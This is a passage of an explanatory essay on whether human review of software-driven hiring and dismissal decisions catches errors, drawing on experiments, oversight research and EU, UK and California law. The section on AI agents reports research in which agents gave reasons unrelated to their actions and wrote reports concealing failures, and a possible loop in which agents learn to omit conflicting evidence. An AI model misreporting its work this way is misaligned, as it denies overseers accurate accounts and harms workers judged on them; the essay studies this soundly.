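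It also matters whether the evidence is about the worker herself. Suppose 100 people leave a warehouse after a night shift, and a scanner at the door counts 95 stolen phones, one per thief, without recording who carried them. An employer that dismissed all 100 would be right about 95 of them. But the evidence against each worker would be the same whether or not she had stolen a phone. Huq explains that dismissing people on such evidence also can't deter theft, because a worker who will lose her job for other people's thefts has no reason to stay honest.

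He sees no such problem when the purpose is to predict something. This separates most hiring decisions from dismissals for misconduct, where the employer claims the worker did something. But a program can use individual evidence too, such as a video of the door, so Huq doesn't think the distinction creates a general right to a human decision.

A rejected applicant needs a less detailed explanation than a dismissed employee. The employer can truthfully tell her that others scored higher, which does not accuse her of anything, although she would need to know what the test measured to notice that it penalised her stammer. An employer who dismisses someone for poor work or misconduct makes a claim about her that her next employer will probably ask about.

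### Somebody who answers for the decision

Tasioulas argues that a judge, unlike software, can commit to a decision and take responsibility for it, and that even the losing side has reason to value this. Defenders of the software reply that people chose the system, the training data and the settings, and can answer for those choices. Tasioulas accepts that this is important but considers it a different kind of responsibility. The head of HR can explain why the firm uses the program, but not why it was right to dismiss this employee, because she never considered that question.

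Hearing from the head of HR may be enough for the applicant, who has never met anyone at the firm. Someone who knows how the test treated all 1,000 applicants could tell her more than a recruiter who vaguely remembers her file. The employee has worked for years with people who know her, so she can reasonably expect one of them to tell her that he made the decision and why.

But adding a person can also make matters worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

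One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The press at first blamed human error, although the operators had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled a feature that might have braked automatically. But the press soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

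Elish doesn't claim that the operators in her examples did nothing wrong, or that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause and found a software error.

Elish writes about accidents and public blame, not personnel decisions or legal liability, but an HR department could easily create the same pattern. A manager might spend 18 seconds on each recommendation she approves. If a court later finds one of the dismissals unfair, she will be the person who approved it, although she had only a single number to go by. The employer can say that a person decided, and the vendor can say that its customer did. A rule that requires only a signature would give the dismissed employee someone to blame,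 but nobody who could explain the decision.

### Respect for what the worker loses

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror, for example, can imagine being the defendant. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants. At work, a program can predict that someone it dismisses will have trouble paying her rent, but it can never be in that position itself. A manager who dismisses someone usually knows that she could lose her own job too, though the owner of the firm may not have that worry.

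A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that this reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. Leniency alone isn't mercy. Luna, the AI store manager, let 17 late arrivals pass, at least partly because it had lost track of its own rule. A merciful manager would know the rule, understand what dismissal would do to the worker, and decide not to enforce the rule.

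Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles serve other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. To prevent careless dismissals, for instance, an employer could guarantee a year's pay to anyone it dismisses, making each dismissal expensive. Huq adds that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it.

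Huq also doubts that people always show more respect than machines. Someone who goes before a human decision-maker has to let a powerful stranger examine her flaws, and the stranger may simply dislike her. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi object to the general argument that machines must be an improvement because people are so flawed. They say it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

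Huq's point fits the applicant well, since she may prefer a program to a stranger who will spend three minutes on her file. It fits the employee less well because she knows her manager, although a manager who reads out a prepared script can be as impersonal as software. The employee could reasonably want someone to ask whether the firm needs to dismiss her at all, given what she would lose, and to have the power to offer a transfer or more training instead.

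### What people find fair

A process can feel fair without being fair. An applicant may have a warm conversation with a recruiter who never hires people with her accent, or a polite chatbot may tell her that it considered her carefully when her score was mostly random. A process can also work well and still feel unfair. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, went back to human choices that were far less successful.

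People don't consistently prefer one kind of decision-maker. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, notes that at least some research finds people consider human judges fairer than AI judges. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if a human might make more errors. Huq quotes a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which some people thought it inherently unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision based on past data.

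Yet in the Philippine call-centre experiment, 78 per cent of applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer, although a recruiter still made the decision. This is consistent with the findings about judges, because someone may be happy for software to ask the questions and still want a person to decide, and a dismissal is more like a criminal sentence than a first interview is. The outcome can also affect people's opinion of the process, since someone who gets the job has less reason to complain. A good test would therefore give everyone the same outcome and vary only who made the decision.

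Perceptions have consequences even when they are mistaken. Huq cites research by Tom Tyler and others linking a chance to be heard by officials with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though newer work has challenged the evidence. Popular feeling can also help create rights. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as on moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But a right that rests only on current preferences may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI.

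### Alternatives to a right to a human decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the developer would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards, and auditors could check the system as a whole. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require in detail.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. But he wants people involved before, after and above the automated decision, not only within it. In a call centre, this could mean that staff help choose what the ratings measure, a dismissed worker can challenge the result, and someone watches for patterns across all dismissals. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, also argue for an individual right to contest decisions, as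 well as rules for the whole system.

Huq's proposal would serve the applicant quite well. She mostly needs a good test that doesn't wrongly exclude people like her, and an auditor with all 1,000 results can check this far better than she can. Huq includes hiring among the decisions that machines could plausibly make.

Huq's proposal does less for the employee. He says machines are not suited to decisions with ethical or other normative components. A program may correctly predict that her ratings will stay low for another year, but the employer still has to decide whether that justifies ending ten years of employment.

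## Does human review catch the errors?

Giving a person the final decision helps the employee only if that person disagrees with the software in the right cases. Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers, of whom 100 have committed misconduct. Its detection system correctly flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900, so 99 of the 189 people flagged did nothing wrong. A manager reviews all 189 cases before anyone loses a job.

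If the reviewer overturns 80 per cent of the false flags, the firm wrongly dismisses about 20 people, compared with about 89 if she overturns 10 per cent. Either way, the firm can truthfully say that a person examined every case.

The review takes 94.5 hours at 30 minutes a case and 6.3 hours at two minutes. If the manager's time costs 40 euros an hour, the longer review costs the firm about 3,500 euros more. If the extra time accounts for the whole improvement, that money prevents 69 wrongful dismissals, at roughly 50 euros each. That would be well worth paying, but more time may not make the manager more accurate.

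The firm can't use how often a manager overrules the system to judge whether she catches its errors. Suppose a careful manager clears 79 innocent people and mistakenly clears nine guilty ones, for 88 overrides. A colleague who picked 88 names at random from the same list would have the same override rate, but would clear about 46 innocent people and 42 guilty ones.

### Experiments with recruiters and biased advice

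The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a program that discriminates. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Half chose whom to hire and half chose whom to lend to. The job applicants were real people who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details such as age, education, gender and nationality, and picked one from each pair. Those hiring earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums.

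One group decided without a program. A second group got advice from a program the researchers called fair, which ignored gender and nationality. A third group got advice from a "generic" program that used both, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Without advice, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair program's advice removed the preference for women, while the generic program's advice led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. They followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

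But the professionals didn't follow either program closely. Even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overruled the software, partly to suit their own preferences, but still discriminated in the direction it suggested.

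In an American experiment, people copied the software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online and gave them four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which let the researchers discard the choices of people who weren't paying attention. Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations, some racially biased. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

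| AI advice | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other candidates | 0% | 9% |

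Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the AI's advice almost exactly and resisted a severe one only a little. In some conditions, even those who thought the advice was poor were still swayed by it. Hiring experience made no clear difference, which partly answers the objection that the participants weren't professional recruiters.

The experiment shows how bias spreads, but provides less evidence on whether reviewers catch individual mistakes. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so a reviewer who used the recommendation to break the tie didn't choose a worse candidate. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so even a careful reviewer may not notice it in a single case. This matters because employers rely heavily on human review. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80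 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group copied the software and the other often ignored it. The Europeans had money at stake and had just written down their own preferences, while the Americans had little time and candidates who were hard to tell apart. Adding a person did not remove the software's bias in either experiment.

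### Does better AI make reviewers careless?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because the person checking it makes less effort. In his model, a reviewer can accept the AI's answer or make the effort to check the case, which always reveals the truth. She checks only when the risk of a mistake outweighs the effort.

Suppose a reviewer dislikes checking a case as much as she dislikes a 10 per cent risk of being wrong. If each of the AI's answers has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI reduces that chance to 5 per cent, she checks none, and five decisions in every 100 are wrong. Her behaviour is reasonable given how much she dislikes checking, so a reminder to stay alert might not change it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming checks always work makes the effect look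 larger than it would be in practice.

He then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a software engineering job, based on mathematical ability alone. The résumés were based on an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every applicant, including the rejected ones, which real employers almost never do. He told recruiters how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters.

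The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters chose correctly 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The better AI alone was right about 85 per cent of the time. Recruiters using it would have matched that if they had accepted every recommendation, so they must have changed many correct recommendations into wrong ones. On this task, the firm would have made the most accurate choices by using the better AI without recruiters.

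Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The statistical evidence was borderline, and the descriptions of the AI given to the two groups differed in how warmly they praised it, as well as in the accuracy they stated. He is more confident about the finding on time and effort.

Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may sometimes get better results with weaker AI, but this evidence is too limited to justify buying a worse tool. It also doesn't justify removing human review from dismissals. The recruiters in the study had to guess a single test score from a file, whereas a manager investigating misconduct can look for new facts.

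### Why reviewers agree with a score

If the manager with the 189 cases opens the first file to a red "high risk" label above the worker's records, she will read the records with that label in mind. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. One remedy is to hide the label until she has written down what she would do. This also leaves a record of how often she changes her mind after seeing the label, and in which direction.

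The form a manager fills in may require her to give reasons if she overrules the system but not if she agrees, so agreeing takes one click. Agreeing is also safer for her career, since she can blame the system for a wrongful dismissal but has to defend herself if she clears someone who did steal. Employers can require a reason in both cases, though a busy manager may soon paste the same sentence into every file.

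Reviewers may also put the firm's wishes ahead of their own judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. A manager who knows that the firm wants to cut staff may infer that it wants her to approve dismissals, even if no one says so.

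Reviewers on short deadlines have little to go on except the score. Wilson and colleagues chose their four-minute limit to match the pace of real résumé screening, about a minute per qualified candidate. But longer reviews won't help much if the reviewer has stopped expecting to find errors. If only one flag in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves every flag is right 99 per cent of the time and rarely hears about the mistakes. The professionals in the European study complained about this lack of feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

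Even repeated practice may not teach reviewers to catch a program's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people had an explanation of how a program worked but still didn't learn, over several rounds, to disregard its poor recommendations.

Sometimes a reviewer couldn't have found the mistake even without these pressures. If a faulty badge reader recorded an employee as absent, the manager who opens the badge log will see the same false absence that the system used. She may read the log for half an hour, with no automation bias, and still approve the dismissal. To catch the error, she needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an account from a colleague who worked beside the employee that day.

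The experiments probably understate what reviewers can do when they have evidence that the program doesn't. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the programs the same information about each applicant. In interviews, the professionals said they were best at assessing a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected a program's wrong advice, perhaps because they had information about the families that the program lacked.

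The evidence for warnings and training is weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's law requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. The European professionals had a more specific warning than that and still followed the discriminatory program. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of their unconscious racial associations before seeing the résumés. Taking the test seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

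### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a union objects to the detection system because more than half of its flags are false, but drops its objection when the firm promises that a manager will review every flag. If the manager overturns only 10 per cent of the false flags, 89 innocent people lose their jobs instead of 99, and the system is now much harder to oppose.

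Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that an overseer without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because having one gives a false sense of legitimacy. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues are concerned that overseers can be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it. Citing Green, they add that effective oversight may be beyond what people can do in some settings.

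Defenders of human review can reply that it should have to pass tests like any other safeguard. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer's presence alone isn't enough.

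The firm could run such a test by writing 20 fictitious cases in which the worker is innocent and mixing them in with the real ones. If the manager clears 16, her estimated success rate is 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. With 100 fictitious cases and 80 successes, the range narrows to 71 to 87 per cent. The firm should also include fictitious cases in which the worker is guilty, since a manager who cleared everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

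Mitchell and colleagues include planting errors to test reviewers among their proposals, but they also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer can reuse the data to judge the reviewers' performance, and that reviewers may start aiming to do well on whatever is measured. A test made of written files also can't show whether a manager would have phoned the colleague who knew about the badge reader, unless someone plays that colleague.

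Testing answers Green's objection only if the firm acts on a bad result. If a test finds that the manager catches 10 per cent of the false flags, the firm has to improve the review, fix the system or stop using it for dismissals. If the firm keeps the manager in place for appearances, she serves the purpose Green warns about.

### When an AI agent has already taken many steps

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight becomes harder when people supervise AI agents, and that long use of automation weakens the skills oversight requires. The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A manager who hasn't handled an attendance case herself for two years may have lost her sense of which explanations are plausible.

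Suppose an AI agent handles lateness. It chooses which months to examine, matches badge records to rotas, writes to the worker, summarises her reply, compares her with colleagues and drafts a warning. The manager receives the draft and a one-page summary. A manager reviewing a simple score could at least check it against the records behind it. Here the agent also chose the records, and it may have left out the month in which the worker was never late or shortened "my manager agreed to this" to "the worker disputes the finding".

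Small error rates add up over many steps. If a case takes ten steps and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of going wrong, about 18 cases in every 100 contain at least one error. A manager who only checks that the letter matches the summary can find mistakes in the last step, which affect about two cases in 100, but not mistakes in the earlier steps, which she never sees.

The agent's own account may not help a reviewer find its errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or produced reports that concealed failures. They recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions, but the logs are long and the agent produces them faster than anyone can read. People who must approve step after step also stop paying close attention, a problem developers call approval fatigue.

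Some steps take effect before any formal decision. The agent may already have told the worker by letter that she is under investigation, or revealed it to her colleagues by questioning them. The manager can refuse to sign the warning, but the worker and her colleagues will still know about the investigation.

Training agents on people's approvals creates a further risk. A tired manager may approve a short, confident summary and question one that mentions conflicting evidence. Training on those choices could favour agents that leave such evidence out. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't claim to have observed it in personnel decisions.

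Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about programmers, and they didn't test their remedies. They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. They say better logs and explanations would help but can themselves be wrong or bias the reader, and that a better interface alone won't fully cure approval fatigue.

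Personnel work is easier to review than programming in one respect, because only a few of an agent's steps directly change a worker's position. An employer could require a manager's approval before each letter, pay change or warning and let the agent collect documents freely in between. The manager would then have fewer approvals to give and more time for each. She would still need to read some of the original records herself, because an agent can do a good deal of harm just by choosing which documents to collect.

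### Approval, appeals and audits

An employer can have a person review a decision before it takes effect, let the worker appeal afterwards, or check a sample of finished cases, and each method catches different errors.

| Type of review | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the decision | Mistakes in a single case, before the worker is harmed | Facts missing from the file, people the system never flagged, and bias that shows only across many cases |
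| Appeal afterwards | Facts that only the worker knows | Mistakes about workers who don't know they can appeal, are afraid to, or have moved on |
| Sampled audit | Careless approvals, patterns across groups, and errors among people who never complained | Rare errors, and most of the individual workers affected |

Approval is the only one of the three that can prevent a wrongful dismissal altogether. It works best if the reviewer can look beyond the file and contact the worker, as in an appeal but before the dismissal. However, she reviews only the cases the system sends her, 189 in the example, so she never learns about the ten guilty workers it missed.

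On appeal, the worker can finally say that her badge reader was faulty. She knows which facts the system got wrong and has a strong reason to point them out, whereas a reviewer with 189 files has to guess where to look. But by then she may have gone weeks without pay. The appeal will also do little good if the person hearing it first reads the system's score and the first manager's approval, since both went against her.

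Auditing a sample of dismissals can quickly show whether a reviewer is careful or careless. If the manager caught 80 per cent of the false flags, roughly a fifth of the people the firm dismissed were innocent, and if she caught 10 per cent, about half were. An auditor who investigated 30 dismissals thoroughly would expect to find about six innocent people in the first case and 15 in the second. At three hours each, the investigations would take 90 hours, slightly less than one full review of all 189 flags. The auditor has to gather independent evidence, because reading the same badge log a third time would confirm the same mistakes.

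Audits are much worse at finding rare errors. The system left 9,811 workers unflagged, ten of whom committed misconduct. A random sample of 100 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of those ten. An audit that finds six wrongful dismissals in a sample of 30 also doesn't identify the innocent people outside the sample, so the firm would have to reopen the remaining cases to help them.

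Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at results over time and changes the system itself. The bias Wilson and colleagues simulated calls for systemic oversight. If a tool nearly always prefers the white candidate when two candidates are equally good, a recruiter can still have a good reason to accept each recommendation. Someone would notice the pattern only by counting the recommendations across hundreds of vacancies.

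Rejected applicants depend on audits more than dismissed workers do, because the recruiter who approves a shortlist never sees their applications and they seldom know enough to appeal. An auditor can at least check whether the software read some of those applications correctly.

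## What does the law require a person to decide?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a person to make every personnel decision. Some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, while others require a person to make particular decisions or to check or supervise the software. Hardly any require an employer to test whether its reviewers catch errors. The call-centre worker's rights depend on where she lives and what the insurer does to her. In California, for instance, she will soon have more protection when software picks her for dismissal than when it rejects her application.

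### The EU's limit on decisions by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It protects applicants, employees and contractors, and it covers any kind of software, including a fixed rule triggered by three late arrivals. Dismissal clearly has legal effects, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that affects people in a similarly significant way.

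Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as "solely" automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it considers the relevant data. A recruiter who reads only the 50 applications above a cut-off has no such involvement in rejecting the 950 below it.

Under Article 22's three exceptions, software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is rarely valid in employment, because an applicant who fears rejection can't freely refuse. The contract exception is more useful to employers. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without an automatic filter. The argument is weaker with 1,000 applications, since one person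 spending three minutes on each could read all of them in 50 hours.

An employer that relies on consent or the contract exception must still let the person put her case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Human review therefore happens after the decision instead of before it, and only for those who ask. The employer must also tell people that software makes the decision and give them meaningful information about its logic. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm.

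### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 would achieve little if a vendor could say it only supplied a score, and its customer could say a person decided. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only general information and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

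The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

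Hiring scores seem to fit this reasoning well. If recruiters reject nearly everyone a program scores below 80, the score is arguably the decision, even if a recruiter clicks "reject" each time. But the court did not say how often a customer must follow a score to be relying on it "strongly". Unlike SCHUFA, many hiring vendors process data on the employer's instructions, so the employer would probably be responsible for the decision rather than the vendor.

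### What Uber's reviewers did

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it runs its European business, after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff investigated such cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the staff's role in the software's decisions was much more than symbolic. It applied Article 22 of the GDPR and required Uber to explain the decisions.

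The court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's software estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud and built profiles that affected which rides each driver got. The court treated these as automated decisions too, so Article 22 can cover how work is allocated as well as who loses it. Ola could not refuse to explain the decisions just by claiming trade secrecy.

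A manager who approves a dismissal every 18 seconds would struggle to pass the test the court applied to Uber. To show that people were really involved, an employer needs records of what its reviewers read, whom they asked and how they decided.

### A proposed change in the EU, and looser rules in Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bundle of changes to the EU's digital laws. The article would list the conditions under which software may decide alone, and an employer could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

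National governments negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU. At first they seemed to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed this in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right again. But its preamble still appears to include the idea that an employer may automate a decision that a person could have made. If that became law, the employer with 1,000 applications could much more easily answer the objection that someone could have read them in 48 hours.

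EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists changes to the GDPR in areas such as scientific research and data breaches, but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament will not begin until its members agree their own position, The Brussels Times reports. Until the two sides agree on a text, the 2018 version of Article 22 applies.

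The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's limits on automated decisions by replacing Article 22 of the UK's GDPR. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an employer may let software make significant decisions alone on most legal grounds, as long as the decisions don't use sensitive data. The employer must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

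The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office says many employers with automated recruitment are likely to be making such decisions without realising it. A British employer can now lawfully reject 950 applicants without anyone reading their applications, provided that it tells them and has a person review the cases of those who ask.

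Ordinary employment law can also require people to take part in a dismissal. A German employer must consult the works council, if there is one, before every dismissal, and a French employer must first invite the employee to a meeting. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that isn't illegal, so workers there depend more on new rules about software.

### Decisions that only a person may make

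Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. There is no exception for consent or contracts. The rule covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, including those who really are self-employed. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that it also applies to cleaning, care work and translation organised through apps.

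Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection addresses a reviewer's fear that clearing a worker will damage her career. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives.

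Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. If a platform closes a courier's account, it must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and she can discuss them with a contact person who has the authority to deal with her case. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. Platforms that break these rules risk fines up to the GDPR maximum.

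However, the directive does not specify how long the person must spend on a case or what evidence she must look at. A platform could give a trained employee the formal authority to decide and then send her 200 accounts an hour to review. A worker would have to argue, much as the drivers did in Amsterdam, that a human had not really made the decision.

Most couriers can't use these rights yet. A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to do this. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had, and eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. The Commission can take late governments to the EU Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany 34 million euros for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers.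 Couriers in countries that are late can still rely on Article 22.

Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive, and employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. The European Parliament, by contrast, asked the Commission in December 2025 for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces, not just on platforms. The Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules, by the end of 2026. Parliament and the EU's national governments would still have to approve any proposal, so office and warehouse workers have no equivalent of Article 10 for now.

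### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", will apply from 1 July 2027. (Two related laws signed at the same time take effect on 1 January.) It covers the discipline and firing of employees in private companies and public bodies. It doesn't cover hiring, promotion, pay or schedules, or protect independent contractors.

The employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software:

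- If it would rely solely on the software, it may not make the decision that way.
- If it relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must receive a written notice.
- If it relies on the software less than that, neither duty applies.

SB 947 does not define "primarily". Suppose an insurer ranks its call-centre staff for layoffs, with a program's score counting for 60 per cent and a manager's rating for 40. The insurer would seem to be relying primarily on the score. But if the manager's rating counted for 60 per cent, and she had read the program's score before giving her rating, the insurer could argue that it relied primarily on her, even though the score had also influenced her rating.

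When the duty applies, the person can corroborate the decision with the data the software used or with other relevant evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. A reviewer could therefore confirm a faulty badge reader's record just by opening the same log. A court might decide that this isn't corroboration, since the word usually implies separate evidence, but the statute expressly allows the original data. If the reviewer can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

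The notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. It must also name a contact for questions. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, but this law gives her no right to a copy.

Andon Labs, whose AI agent Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker in San Francisco, would probably have to follow these rules if the same thing happened after July 2027. The company could likely corroborate the recommendation by checking the record of 17 late shifts. It wouldn't have to find out why the worker was late or whether the worker believed Luna tolerated the lateness.

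### How the bill changed

Earlier drafts would have required more. The March 2026 draft would have required a reviewer to investigate independently even when software only assisted with a decision, according to an analysis for the California Senate's labour committee. The June draft kept this requirement only for cases where the employer relied primarily on the software, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

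| | March draft | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Reliance that triggers the check | Any assistance | Primary reliance | Primary reliance |
| Reviewer's task | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the same data |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
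| Lawsuits by workers under the act | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions about workers' behaviour | Ban | Ban on using them for employment decisions | Ban on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights |

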